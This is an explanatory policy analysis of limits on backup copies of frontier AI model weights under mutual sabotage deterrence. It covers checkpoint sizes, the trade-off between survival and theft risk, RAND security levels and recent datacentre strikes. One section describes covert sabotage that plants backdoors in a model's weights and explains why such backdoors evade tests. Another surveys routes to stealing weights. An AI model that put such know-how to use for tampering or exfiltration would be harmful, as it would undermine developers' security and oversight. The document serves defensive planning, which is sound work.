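# Limits on backup copies of frontier AI model weights under mutual vulnerability

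## Model weights, backups and deterrence by sabotage

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the code that runs them, they make up the working model. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone who holds the files can copy them, and developers keep backups in case machines fail, buildings burn or intruders delete files. Since 2025 some strategists have argued that rival states are safer if each can sabotage the other's most advanced AI projects, because neither would then dare to race for dominance. Backups of the most capable models may weaken that threat, but they also give thieves more copies to target. One conceivable response is a copy cap, an agreed limit on how many copies of a model's weights may exist, or on where and in what form states may keep them.

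Suppose a state trains its best model in one large datacentre at home, then copies the finished weights to a few drives and flies them to a vault in an allied country. A rival's intelligence service learns of the flight but can't tell from the drives why the copy was made. It could be an ordinary precaution, or the state could be planning to push ahead despite threats and want its model to survive the loss of the datacentre. If the rival wrongly assumes the copy is a precaution, it loses some of its power to stop a dangerous project, but the opposite mistake may lead it to attack a state that only wanted insurance.

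Some of what the rival needs to know is technical, such as whether the drives hold a finished or half-trained model, whether the vault has a network connection, and whether the ally owns enough chips to run the model.

### Weights, checkpoints and kinds of copy

Training a frontier model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way. Engineers therefore have the system save its state at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. After a crash, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and loses only the work done since. A checkpoint contains the weights at that moment, plus the other data needed to resume training exactly where it stopped. Once training ends, the developer can discard the other data, because the weights and the code are enough to run the model.

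Engineers sometimes call a file of weights alone a "checkpoint", as the software company Red Hat does in its instructions for running Mistral's Large 3 model. Here, "checkpoint" always means the larger saved state from which training can resume.

A backup copy is a stored copy of weights or checkpoints that its owner keeps for recovery and does not use to answer requests. The copies that do answer requests are serving replicas. To make one, a server reads the weights from disk and loads them into the memory of AI chips, usually several because the whole model does not fit on one. Red Hat's instructions spread Large 3 across eight chips. A company with many customers runs many such groups of chips, each holding a complete set of weights. Backups and serving replicas differ more in purpose than in content, so after a disaster an engineer could rebuild the lost files from a surviving replica.

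Storage can also be online or offline. An online copy has a live network connection, so software can read it within seconds and replace it whenever a new version appears, but an intruder with the right passwords may be able to delete or alter it along with the original. An offline copy sits on tapes or drives that a person has to fetch and connect before anyone can use it, so an intruder needs somebody on site to reach it. Offline copies also go out of date. If staff refresh them once a month, the checkpoint they restore may be a month behind the training run it came from. Owners can encrypt either kind so that a thief or a host government can't use it without the key.

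### How large the files are

Leading American developers generally do not publish the size of their models, so this section uses the size of Mistral's Large 4, which has 1.05 trillion parameters according to Mistral (2026). Parameters here mean the same thing as weights. Large 4 is only a guide to size, because a cap on copies would be pointless for an open-weight model that anyone may download. Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gave 27 October 2026 as the planned release date for the weights.

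The size of a weight file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, a common precision for storing models, Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters take up about 2.1 terabytes (TB). At 8 bits, they take up 1.05 TB. The model also has a separate component for images with 1.6 billion parameters, which would add a negligible amount, about 3 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, if the 1.05 trillion figure excludes it.

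Mistral's Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which the model uses only some groups of its parameters for each piece of text. Mistral's page lists 52 billion active parameters, while Exame, reporting on the test version, gave 49 billion. The active count determines how much computation each word takes, but not the size of the file, which must contain every group because the next piece of text may use any of them.

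Going from 16 bits to 8 rounds each number more coarsely, which usually lowers quality slightly but can reduce the hardware a copy needs. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Large 4's 675-billion-parameter predecessor fits on a single server at 8 bits but needs several at 16. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, for example, has 1,128 GB of memory across those chips, which is enough for the weights at 8 bits (675 GB) but not at 16 (1,350 GB).

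A training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights. A reasonable illustrative figure is 14 bytes per parameter, though the actual number depends on the developer's training setup. The 14 bytes break down as follows for a model with 1.05 trillion parameters.

| What the checkpoint holds | Bytes per parameter | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| The same weights at 32 bits | 4 | 4.2 TB |
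| Running average of each weight's gradient | 4 | 4.2 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4.2 TB |
| Whole checkpoint | 14 | 14.7 TB |

Training needs the second, 32-bit set of weights because each step changes a weight by a tiny amount, often too small for a 16-bit number to record. In the 16-bit format that many developers use for training, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives a sum that rounds back to 1. The system therefore does the fast calculations with the 16-bit weights and adds up the small changes in the 32-bit set.

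The two averages belong to the optimiser, the rule that decides how far to move each weight. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if one weight moved slightly. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight w, where g is the latest gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The optimizer then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v. The first average, m, smooths out noise in the direction of the steps. The second, v, makes the steps smaller for weights with large gradients. The constants β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, so both averages depend on many earlier steps, and nobody can work them out from the weights alone. Someone who has only the weights can still train the model further, but has to rebuild the averages from zero. The checkpoint doesn't need to include the gradient, because the next step calculates a new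 one. It also records details such as the run's position in the training data, which take up almost no space.

Developers can reduce these figures. For example, storing both averages at 16 bits would bring the total down to 10 bytes per parameter, or 10.5 TB. Ordinary hard drives that hold more than 20 TB are on sale, so either way one drive could hold the entire checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model.

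### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea that rivals should stay vulnerable to each other's sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). The paper proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

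The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from the fear that one state could gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might even find a way around their nuclear deterrents. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of this argument, describes the most plausible route to this position as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow into a lead that nobody can close. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would harm its rivals too. Rivals therefore have a reason to act before the project is complete, whether they expect it to succeed or fail.

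A state's possible actions against a rival's AI project form a ladder of escalation. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Above that are open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and then physical attacks on the datacentre itself. On the top rung, the conflict spreads beyond AI to wider hostilities or threats against other things the rival values. Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack", whatever the means.

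They think states will drift into something like this situation anyway, and much of their advice is about keeping it stable. They advise states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that a small act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war, to build datacentres away from cities, and to reach understandings not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restrained missile defences. This last piece of advice runs against ordinary security practice, which treats any added protection as a gain. Under MAIM, each side's exposure reassures the other, and fortifying a datacentre gives the rival a reason to strike before the work is complete. In their later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja put the advice a little more loosely, warning against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They add that a state which hardens its project while refusing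 to negotiate has confirmed its intentions.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can work because frontier development depends on vulnerable hardware. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that nobody can easily put them underground. In September 2025 they judged security at most AI companies to be remarkably lax. They also argue that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These arguments apply much less well to weights that have left the datacentre than to datacentres and chip factories, because a stored drive is small, gives off no heat and is easy to keep underground.

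The proposal does not address backup copies, although they seem an obvious subject for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* explains what weights are and has a section on information security, but it does not discuss backups or propose a limit on copies of any sort. Its references to copying are to AI systems that copy themselves or that their operators run in large numbers. The essay by Hendrycks and Khoja does not mention backups either. The advice against fortifying could arguably cover a copy kept abroad, as a kind of fortification, but the proposal does not state this. A reader could just as well infer the opposite, since the understandings that Hendrycks and colleagues call for concern datacentres, which can train models, and not stored drives, which cannot.

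### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as a well-defended border discourages an invasion. Deterrence by punishment discourages an action by threatening harm in response, even if the action succeeds, as the threat of ruinous nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike.

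MAIM relies mainly on denial. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from nuclear deterrence and describe it as pre-emption, in which a state disrupts a threatening project before it succeeds rather than retaliating after an attack. They conclude that MAIM can work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage. That seems right for denial, since a corrupted training run is equally useless whoever corrupted it. Punishment is harder to threaten anonymously, and the top rung of the ladder, which includes threats to things other than AI, is closer to punishment.

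A small calculation shows what depends on the distinction. Let V be the value to a state of winning dominance, C the cost of trying, and q the probability that sabotage defeats the attempt. Giving up is worth zero. If denial is all the state has to fear, trying is worth

(1 − q)V − C

and the state will try whenever that is above zero. With illustrative values of 100 for V and 10 for C, sabotage has to succeed more than nine times in ten before the state is better off giving up. Now add a punishment K that falls on the state whenever the sabotage succeeds. Trying is then worth (1 − q)V − C − qK, and with K at 50, sabotage that works a little over six times in ten is enough to deter. Without K, the state that tries and fails ends up with no AI programme, and the state that gives up ends up in the same position apart from the money spent, an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from the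 RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues. Their answer is partly about C: a state that wants to race under threat has to spend heavily on protection, and that money no longer goes into research.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what deterrence by sabotage would require: clear red lines that states can monitor, the ability and will to carry out the threat, a large enough threat, and an opponent who weighs costs and benefits as expected. It describes whether these conditions will hold for AI as unclear. Other critics, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, are more doubtful.

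A backup mainly affects q in the formula. If sabotage wipes or corrupts files, a clean copy elsewhere may undo the damage within days, which lowers q. If sabotage destroys the chips, the state still has a copy of the model but fewer machines to run it or train its successor, so q may hardly change.

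## What a backup saves after a strike, an outage or covert sabotage

If an attack destroys the datacentre that holds an AI model, a backup may be the only copy left. If the attack only causes a short power cut, nobody needs the backup. If covert sabotage leaves the datacentre running on damaged files, a backup is useful only if staff made it before the damage began. A backup cannot restore lost chips, which often take longer to replace than the files.

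### Destroyed sites and outages

When a missile or a fire destroys a datacentre, the owner loses the chips and every copy of the weights in the building. To recover, the owner must first find a surviving copy, which could be a backup in a vault or a serving replica in another city. If the copy is encrypted, staff also need the key, which is lost if it was stored only in the destroyed building. They then load the file onto other chips, along with the code that runs it, and check that the model answers test questions as it did before. Finding enough idle chips can take far longer than moving the file. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second transfers the 2.1 TB of weights in the earlier example in about half an hour, and the 14.7 TB checkpoint in a little over three hours.

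A backup's age matters only if the model is still in training. Finished weights no longer change, so a backup made a year ago restores the same model as one made yesterday.

An outage leaves the files intact. If someone cuts a datacentre's power and engineers restore it two days later, the owner loses two days. A backup shortens the delay only if the owner has spare chips elsewhere and can get the model running on them before the first site comes back, and the owner often has to guess when that will be. A team that restarts a training run from last week's checkpoint repeats a week of work, and the original site may come back the next morning with newer files.

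An apparent outage sometimes turns out to be a permanent loss. In the first days of March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged datacentres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. Within days AWS reported progress on recovery at the Emirati sites.

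Six months later, AWS gave up on data that existed only in one of its three Emirati zones because it could not restore it, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A zone is a datacentre, or a cluster of them, that AWS keeps physically apart from the others. The Bahrain region was still effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had by then recovered elsewhere from backups or other copies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

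### Silent corruption and dated versions

Covert sabotage is harder to undo because nobody knows when to begin the recovery. Tampering with a model's weights or training data can make the model perform worse. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that leaves the model behaving normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers it.

Some backups are live mirrors, which means that software updates the second copy whenever the first one changes. A mirror protects well against a broken disk but is nearly useless against sabotage, because the software copies all changes within seconds, including deletions, whether an engineer or a saboteur made them.

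To recover from corruption, staff need dated copies of the weights that nobody can alter. They have to keep these copies apart from the working system, on disconnected drives or at least under separate passwords, or the saboteur can corrupt them too.

Suppose a training run starts on day 0 and staff save a checkpoint to offline drives every seven days. A saboteur begins feeding bad data into the run on day 50, and the engineers notice on day 71. Their latest clean checkpoint is from day 49, so they go back to it and lose 22 days of training. If they had saved space by keeping only the two newest checkpoints, from days 63 and 70, both would contain the damage and the run would have to start again from day 0. To be safe, a project has to keep each checkpoint for as long as sabotage might go unnoticed, plus the interval between copies.

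Besides the clean checkpoint, the engineers need dated copies of the training data and code, because the second attempt will repeat the damage if the bad data are still in the training set. A backup of finished weights would not help them recover an unfinished run, but it would let the developer keep using its previous model in the meantime.

The engineers also have to find out which versions are clean. If they have a test that exposes the damage, they can run it on the middle version, discard half the candidates, and repeat. This finds the last clean version among 30 daily ones in no more than five tests. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and it almost always changes if anyone alters the file. It exposes tampering with a stored copy, but it can't reveal damage that entered during training, because the system calculated it from weights that were already bad.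 A well-made backdoor may pass every test the engineers think to run. They would then have to choose a restart date from other evidence, such as login records, and might throw away months of good work to be sure.

David Abecassis, who wrote the essay on MAIM that MIRI published, thinks this kind of sabotage would set a developer back without stopping the project. Developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, so they would probably notice interference before the phase ended. Even if they noticed late, they could restore the last good version. This argument is convincing for sabotage that makes the model visibly worse, but less so for a backdoor, which a competent saboteur would design not to affect the usual performance measures. It also assumes that the developer kept a version from before the sabotage.

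### The chance that a copy survives

Strikes and fires raise a simpler question, which is how many copies are enough. Suppose a state keeps copies at n sites, and an attack destroys each site with probability p, independently of the others. The attack destroys all of them with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − pⁿ

The middle column of the table shows results for an illustrative p of 0.4. The right-hand column adds a risk common to the sites.

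| Number of copies | Chance that at least one survives, independent sites | The same, with a 10% chance that one failure destroys every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

If the sites are independent, the first few copies provide most of the protection. A second copy raises the chance that at least one survives by 24 percentage points, and a fifth raises it by about 1.5, but each copy gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights.

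The value of p depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A vault that no foreign intelligence service has found is fairly safe from missiles. If the attacker has found all the vaults and can hit each one with probability 0.8, a state with five copies has only a 67% chance of keeping at least one.

The formula also assumes that each site survives or fails independently of the others, which is often untrue. If all the sites share a network, an intruder who gets into one may reach the rest. If they all use one supplier's backup software, a single flaw in it exposes them all. An administrator who can delete every copy is a risk however far apart the sites are, because a rival can bribe the administrator or steal the password.

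To put a number on this, let s be the probability of a shared failure that destroys every copy at once. The chance that at least one survives becomes

(1 − s)(1 − pⁿ)

With s at 0.1, the chance that at least one copy survives can't exceed 0.90, however many copies the state keeps under one administrator. Spending on separating copies then helps more than spending on extra ones. With three copies under one administrator, the chance is 0.84, and a fourth under the same administrator raises it to 0.88. If the fourth is instead kept offline, out of the administrator's reach, and faces only the ordinary 0.4 risk of destruction, the chance rises to 0.94.

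The Gulf strikes were a plainer case of supposedly independent sites failing together. AWS separates its zones so that one fire or power failure should not affect two of them, and Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing a single datacentre would normally matter little to Amazon's operations. But all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, so that data can pass between them quickly. Goel (2026), in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, reported that drones had directly hit two of the three Emirati zones, and that AWS was telling customers to recover from backups in other regions. AWS eventually declared the data of only one Emirati zone beyond recovery, so a second copy in a neighbouring zone was still worth having, although a copy on another continent would have been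 available at once.

### Regaining the files and regaining the chips

A backup can't be used until there are chips to run it on, so after a strike it shortens only the time needed to recover the model, not the time needed to regain chips. If regaining chips takes time C, retraining the model from scratch takes T, and restoring it from a backup takes R, the total delay is C + T without a backup and C + R with one.

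The following figures are illustrative. They assume that retraining takes four months and that restoring takes three days, or about 0.1 months.

| Time to regain chips | Delay without a backup | Delay with a backup | Share of the delay that the backup removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 months | 12.1 months | 24% |
| 1 month | 5 months | 1.1 months | 78% |

The backup saves 3.9 months in both rows. That is a modest improvement for a state that needs a year to replace its chips, but a state with spare datacentres, or with the power to take over other people's, gets its model back almost five times as fast.

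Retraining may well be quicker the second time, because the developer already knows which settings work without repeating the experiments that found them, and replacement chips may be faster than the old ones. If retraining takes two months, the backup saves only 1.9 months. The saving is also smaller when the strike interrupts a run. Suppose the strike comes three months into a four-month run, and the latest off-site checkpoint is a week old. After regaining its chips, the state spends three days restoring the checkpoint, a week repeating lost work and a month finishing the run. The checkpoint saves a little over two and a half months compared with starting again.

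In another respect, the table understates what a backup can do. It uses one figure for regaining chips, but training a frontier model takes thousands of them, while a finished model may run on a single server, as Mistral's Large 3 does at 8 bits. Suppose it takes a month to find enough chips to run the old model and a year to find enough to train a new one. The state then has its old model working after 1.1 months with a backup, compared with 16 months without one. Even with the backup, it can't train a successor until the year is up, so the backup undoes the strike only if the state mainly wanted the model it had rather than the one it planned to build next.

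Old weights also lose value while the state waits for chips. After a year without them, its engineers would probably prefer to train a better model with newer methods, and the backup would serve as a stopgap until they finished.

The best real-world evidence so far on how long it takes to regain chips comes from the Gulf, and it supports the longer figure. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than six months after the strikes, the damaged AWS facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and the company had given no date for completing repairs. AI datacentres tend to be far larger than ordinary cloud facilities like these, which makes them easier to hit and more expensive to replace, at an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. However, a company can also regain chips without repairing the building, by moving its work to other datacentres it has, which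 can take only days.

Software sabotage may destroy fewer chips than a strike would. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites, and different organisations run different kinds. The essay therefore predicts that the victims would spot such an attack and stop it, by switching off the power if necessary, well before it reached most of the hardware.

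### Simulated strikes on American and Chinese chips

One simulation estimates how long physical attacks on chips would delay American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. It measures progress in effective compute, the amount of calculation a country's chips can do, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the calculation, each chip's effective compute doubles.

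The simulation sets a target, the effective compute needed to train the model that the attacker wants to prevent, and projects how many chips each country will have. It takes world growth from a forecast by Romeo Dean and divides the total between countries and sites using data from the research organisation Epoch AI and other estimates. China's share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 14% to 9% by the date of the strike, assuming tighter controls cut off some of its imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips. A model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how far this computing power improves algorithms. The simulation then removes chips at a chosen date, runs the projection again, and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

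It groups the attacks into three scenarios:

- **Minimal strikes** hit either the largest datacentres or the factories that make and package advanced chips. Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's present computing power has surprisingly little effect, because each year's new chips outnumber the last year's. Attacks on the factories have a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but they have to come early, before the country has installed most of the chips it needs.
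- **Medium strikes** hit datacentres and factories together. The longest delay is not much greater than from hitting the factories alone, but the attack stays effective until later in the race, since a country that has lost its installed chips depends more on new ones.
- **Maximal strikes** continue indefinitely. The attacker destroys 90% of the country's computing power at the start and then 90% of whatever it adds each month. This works far better than a single blow, and would amount to a permanent bombing campaign against a nuclear power.

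The simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never causes a delay of more than three years in any scenario, because algorithms are improving too fast by then. Even a single round of strikes would probably have to hit several dozen targets.

The defending state can recover much of the lost time by pooling its chips. In the simulation, the government gives the leading company nine-tenths of the surviving computing power and of any built later, and the company stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company may even have more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

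These results depend on a forecast of chip growth that could easily be wrong, and on the assumption that the defending state keeps to its building plans regardless of cost. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure new datacentres while existing ones are under missile attack. If they did, and the government didn't step in, the delay would be longer.

The simulation models destroyed chips but not lost weights, so it can't show how much a backup would save. Its figures do help put the saving in proportion. If retraining takes four months, losing the weights as well as the chips would add a third to a one-year delay but only about 7% to a five-year delay. Even the 7% may be an overestimate, since a state that waits years for chips has little reason to recreate its old model. But a state whose AI systems do much of its research would also have to do without them until it had retrained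 them, and four months of slower research could add further to the delay.

### Backups in other countries

Governments have kept backups of public records abroad for years. A wave of cyberattacks in 2007 destroyed no data in Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, but it gave a strong push to plans for storing copies outside the country, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement in 2017 for what they call a data embassy, which backs up ten datasets, according to a fact sheet by e-Estonia (2020). Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg* lists the population, business and land registers and the treasury's records among them.

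The data embassy's servers are in Luxembourg, but Estonia controls them, and they have the same kind of immunity as an embassy building. A spokeswoman for the Estonian economics ministry told AFP (2017) that the purpose was to be able to restart the state's systems from copies held abroad. Estonia therefore wanted computing power there as well as storage, and according to the OECD's description of the project, the servers must be able to run critical services. This was cheap to arrange because a land register runs on ordinary machines. An equivalent for a frontier model would need expensive AI chips kept idle, or a promise from the host to lend some in an emergency.

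Estonia stores different data in different places. In a pilot project, it copied its official record of laws (the State Gazette) and the president's website to Microsoft's commercial cloud, since neither holds secrets. It also keeps backups and live services on government machines in Estonia, according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. Monaco covers only about two square kilometres, so it can't put two sites far apart. In 2021 it signed an agreement for its own data embassy in Luxembourg.

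Estonia has not had to rebuild its registers from Luxembourg after an attack, but Ukraine has had to rely on backups abroad during a war. Ukrainian rules had kept important state data on servers inside the country until about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when parliament allowed ministries to use cloud services abroad. Over the following weeks, officials copied registers and other records to datacentres elsewhere in Europe, using both the internet and portable storage devices. Russia aimed one of its early missile attacks at a government datacentre. Public services stayed online, in part because they no longer depended on buildings within range of Russian missiles.

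The United Arab Emirates normally requires many domestic organisations to keep their data in the country, but it has let some of them move data abroad during the long AWS repairs that followed the drone strikes, people in the industry told The Wall Street Journal. The permission came too late for any organisation whose only copies were in the ruined zone. Similar rules could delay foreign backups of model weights, since a state that forbids exporting weights would have to make an exception before a crisis for such a backup to exist.

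## How each extra copy adds to the risk of theft

A thief needs to reach only one copy of a model, whereas an attacker who wants to destroy it for good has to reach them all. The thief also avoids the cost of training, for which *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights requires only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its structure, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. The owner can't take the stolen files back, and a rival state may study them to plan a maiming attack.

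### What comes with a copy

A backup in a foreign vault needs staff to write the files, carry the drives, replace the ones that fail and destroy the old ones. A rival can bribe or threaten any of these people, and an honest employee can lose a drive. Suppliers provide the storage equipment and perhaps run the building. An online backup also has a network link and administrator accounts, which an intruder can attack from anywhere.

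A vault abroad stands on land that the host government controls. Immunity like that of Estonia's servers in Luxembourg legally bars the host from entering but doesn't physically stop it. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations within their own borders.

Spare copies also tend to get less attention than the original. RAND lists them as a separate route to theft, because a security team may guard a backup poorly or not know that it exists. Researchers make temporary copies and forget them, and training runs leave old checkpoints behind. In one of RAND's examples from outside AI, attackers took user data from backups that Uber kept in a less secure environment. In another, someone dropped a USB stick in the street with Heathrow Airport's security plans on it, unencrypted.

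### Offline backups and serving replicas

A serving replica is much harder to guard than a drive in a vault. In practice, chips can't compute with encrypted weights, so the replica must keep them decrypted while it runs. It takes requests through a network link and depends on software that engineers keep changing. Its answers also carry a little information about the weights. RAND's experts rated reconstructing a model from its answers anywhere from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

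Confidential computing reduces the exposure by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it in 2024, although it was not yet ready for everyday use. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the makers of commercial AI chips still do not claim to protect against physical attacks, so the technique offers little assurance against someone who can handle the hardware.

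An offline encrypted backup handles no requests, and a thief who steals the drive still needs the key. But staff have to connect the drive whenever they refresh the backup, and malware can cross that connection. RAND cites a review by the security company ESET that identified 17 malware toolkits that reached isolated networks through USB devices over 15 years. Finished weights need only one such connection, while a training run with monthly backups needs one every month.

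### RAND's security levels

The standard advice to keep copies few and closely watched comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could manage each one. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another, so a single neglected copy can expose the weights to theft even if every other copy is well protected.

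The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption and a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and regular searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few centrally managed storage locations |
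| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate systems, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

RAND advises developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, and treats this as a precondition for many other protections. For example, a developer can't log access to a copy it has lost track of. At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy of the full weights, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one.

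None of this requires a developer to keep only one copy. RAND's SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and production, and SL4 allows several protected sites. However, the report covers only theft, not how to keep a model available after an attack, and at SL5 it puts security well ahead of availability. A developer that took the advice to its extreme and kept every copy in one heavily guarded building could lose the model to a single missile.

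### Weight security in 2025 and 2026

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while others were far behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists from AI companies, government and datacentre operators, but these were her personal estimates, since the companies had not published their levels. She also said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, which RAND's SL2 rules out.

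The task force published its first draft standard in March 2026. Security that meets the standard is meant to withstand an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Each set of usable weights sits in a "weight enclave", an isolated system inside a single facility. A developer may have enclaves at several sites but may not network them directly, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft shows that tight security is compatible with more than one copy, provided that each site is isolated and well guarded.

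Running a trained model at this level may be possible sooner. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that SL5 sites for running trained models could be built with proven technology. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A government might keep an emergency replica in one, but a company could hardly use one to run a public chatbot.

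Rules for the industry are also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, examines threats to AI datacentres and gaps in their security. NIST (2026) also held a workshop with talks on the SL5 standard and a separate RAND standard for SL3. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of checking that developers follow security standards, drawing on security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They rated only government-enforced standards "high" for security, but thought these would also burden companies most. They rated self-regulation lowest for security.

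In a 2024 report, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a Mistral model followed in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are weak evidence of how often spies break into well-guarded storage. Public cases are a poor guide to that anyway, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

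### Theft set against survival

Let q be the chance that a thief steals a usable copy from one site in a year. If the state keeps copies at n sites and each theft succeeds or fails independently, the thief fails everywhere with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative q of 0.1. It also shows the chance that at least one copy survives an attack, assuming the same 0.4 risk of destruction at each site as before.

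| Full copies | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Chance that a thief gets at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.41 |

Each further copy improves the chance of survival by much less than the one before, but adds almost as much theft risk. A third copy raises the chance of survival by about 10 percentage points and the risk of theft by 8. A fourth raises the chance of survival by only 4 points and the risk of theft by 7. If the state considers theft exactly as bad as losing every copy, it should stop at three.

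More generally, let D be the damage from losing every copy and S the damage from theft. A state that already has n copies gains from another one as long as

pⁿ(1 − p)D > q(1 − q)ⁿS

where p is the chance that an attack destroys a given site. If theft is three times as bad as total loss, even the second copy isn't worth having. Theft could well be worse, since a state that loses its model may be able to retrain it in months.

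The table also overstates the benefit of backups, because the survival column assumes an attack, while the theft risk is present even in years of peace. If there is a one in ten chance of a major attack in a given year, the second copy's 24-point benefit falls to 2.4 points, against 9 points of theft risk. By these figures, the state should keep a single copy, but they assume that every copy is equally easy to steal. An encrypted drive in a vault should be much harder to steal in usable form than a serving replica.

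### Encryption and the key

Encryption makes the weights look like random data. With a 256-bit key, no thief could try enough keys to find the right one. Security therefore depends on protecting a 32-byte key, which somebody could write on a slip of paper, rather than a 2.1 TB file.

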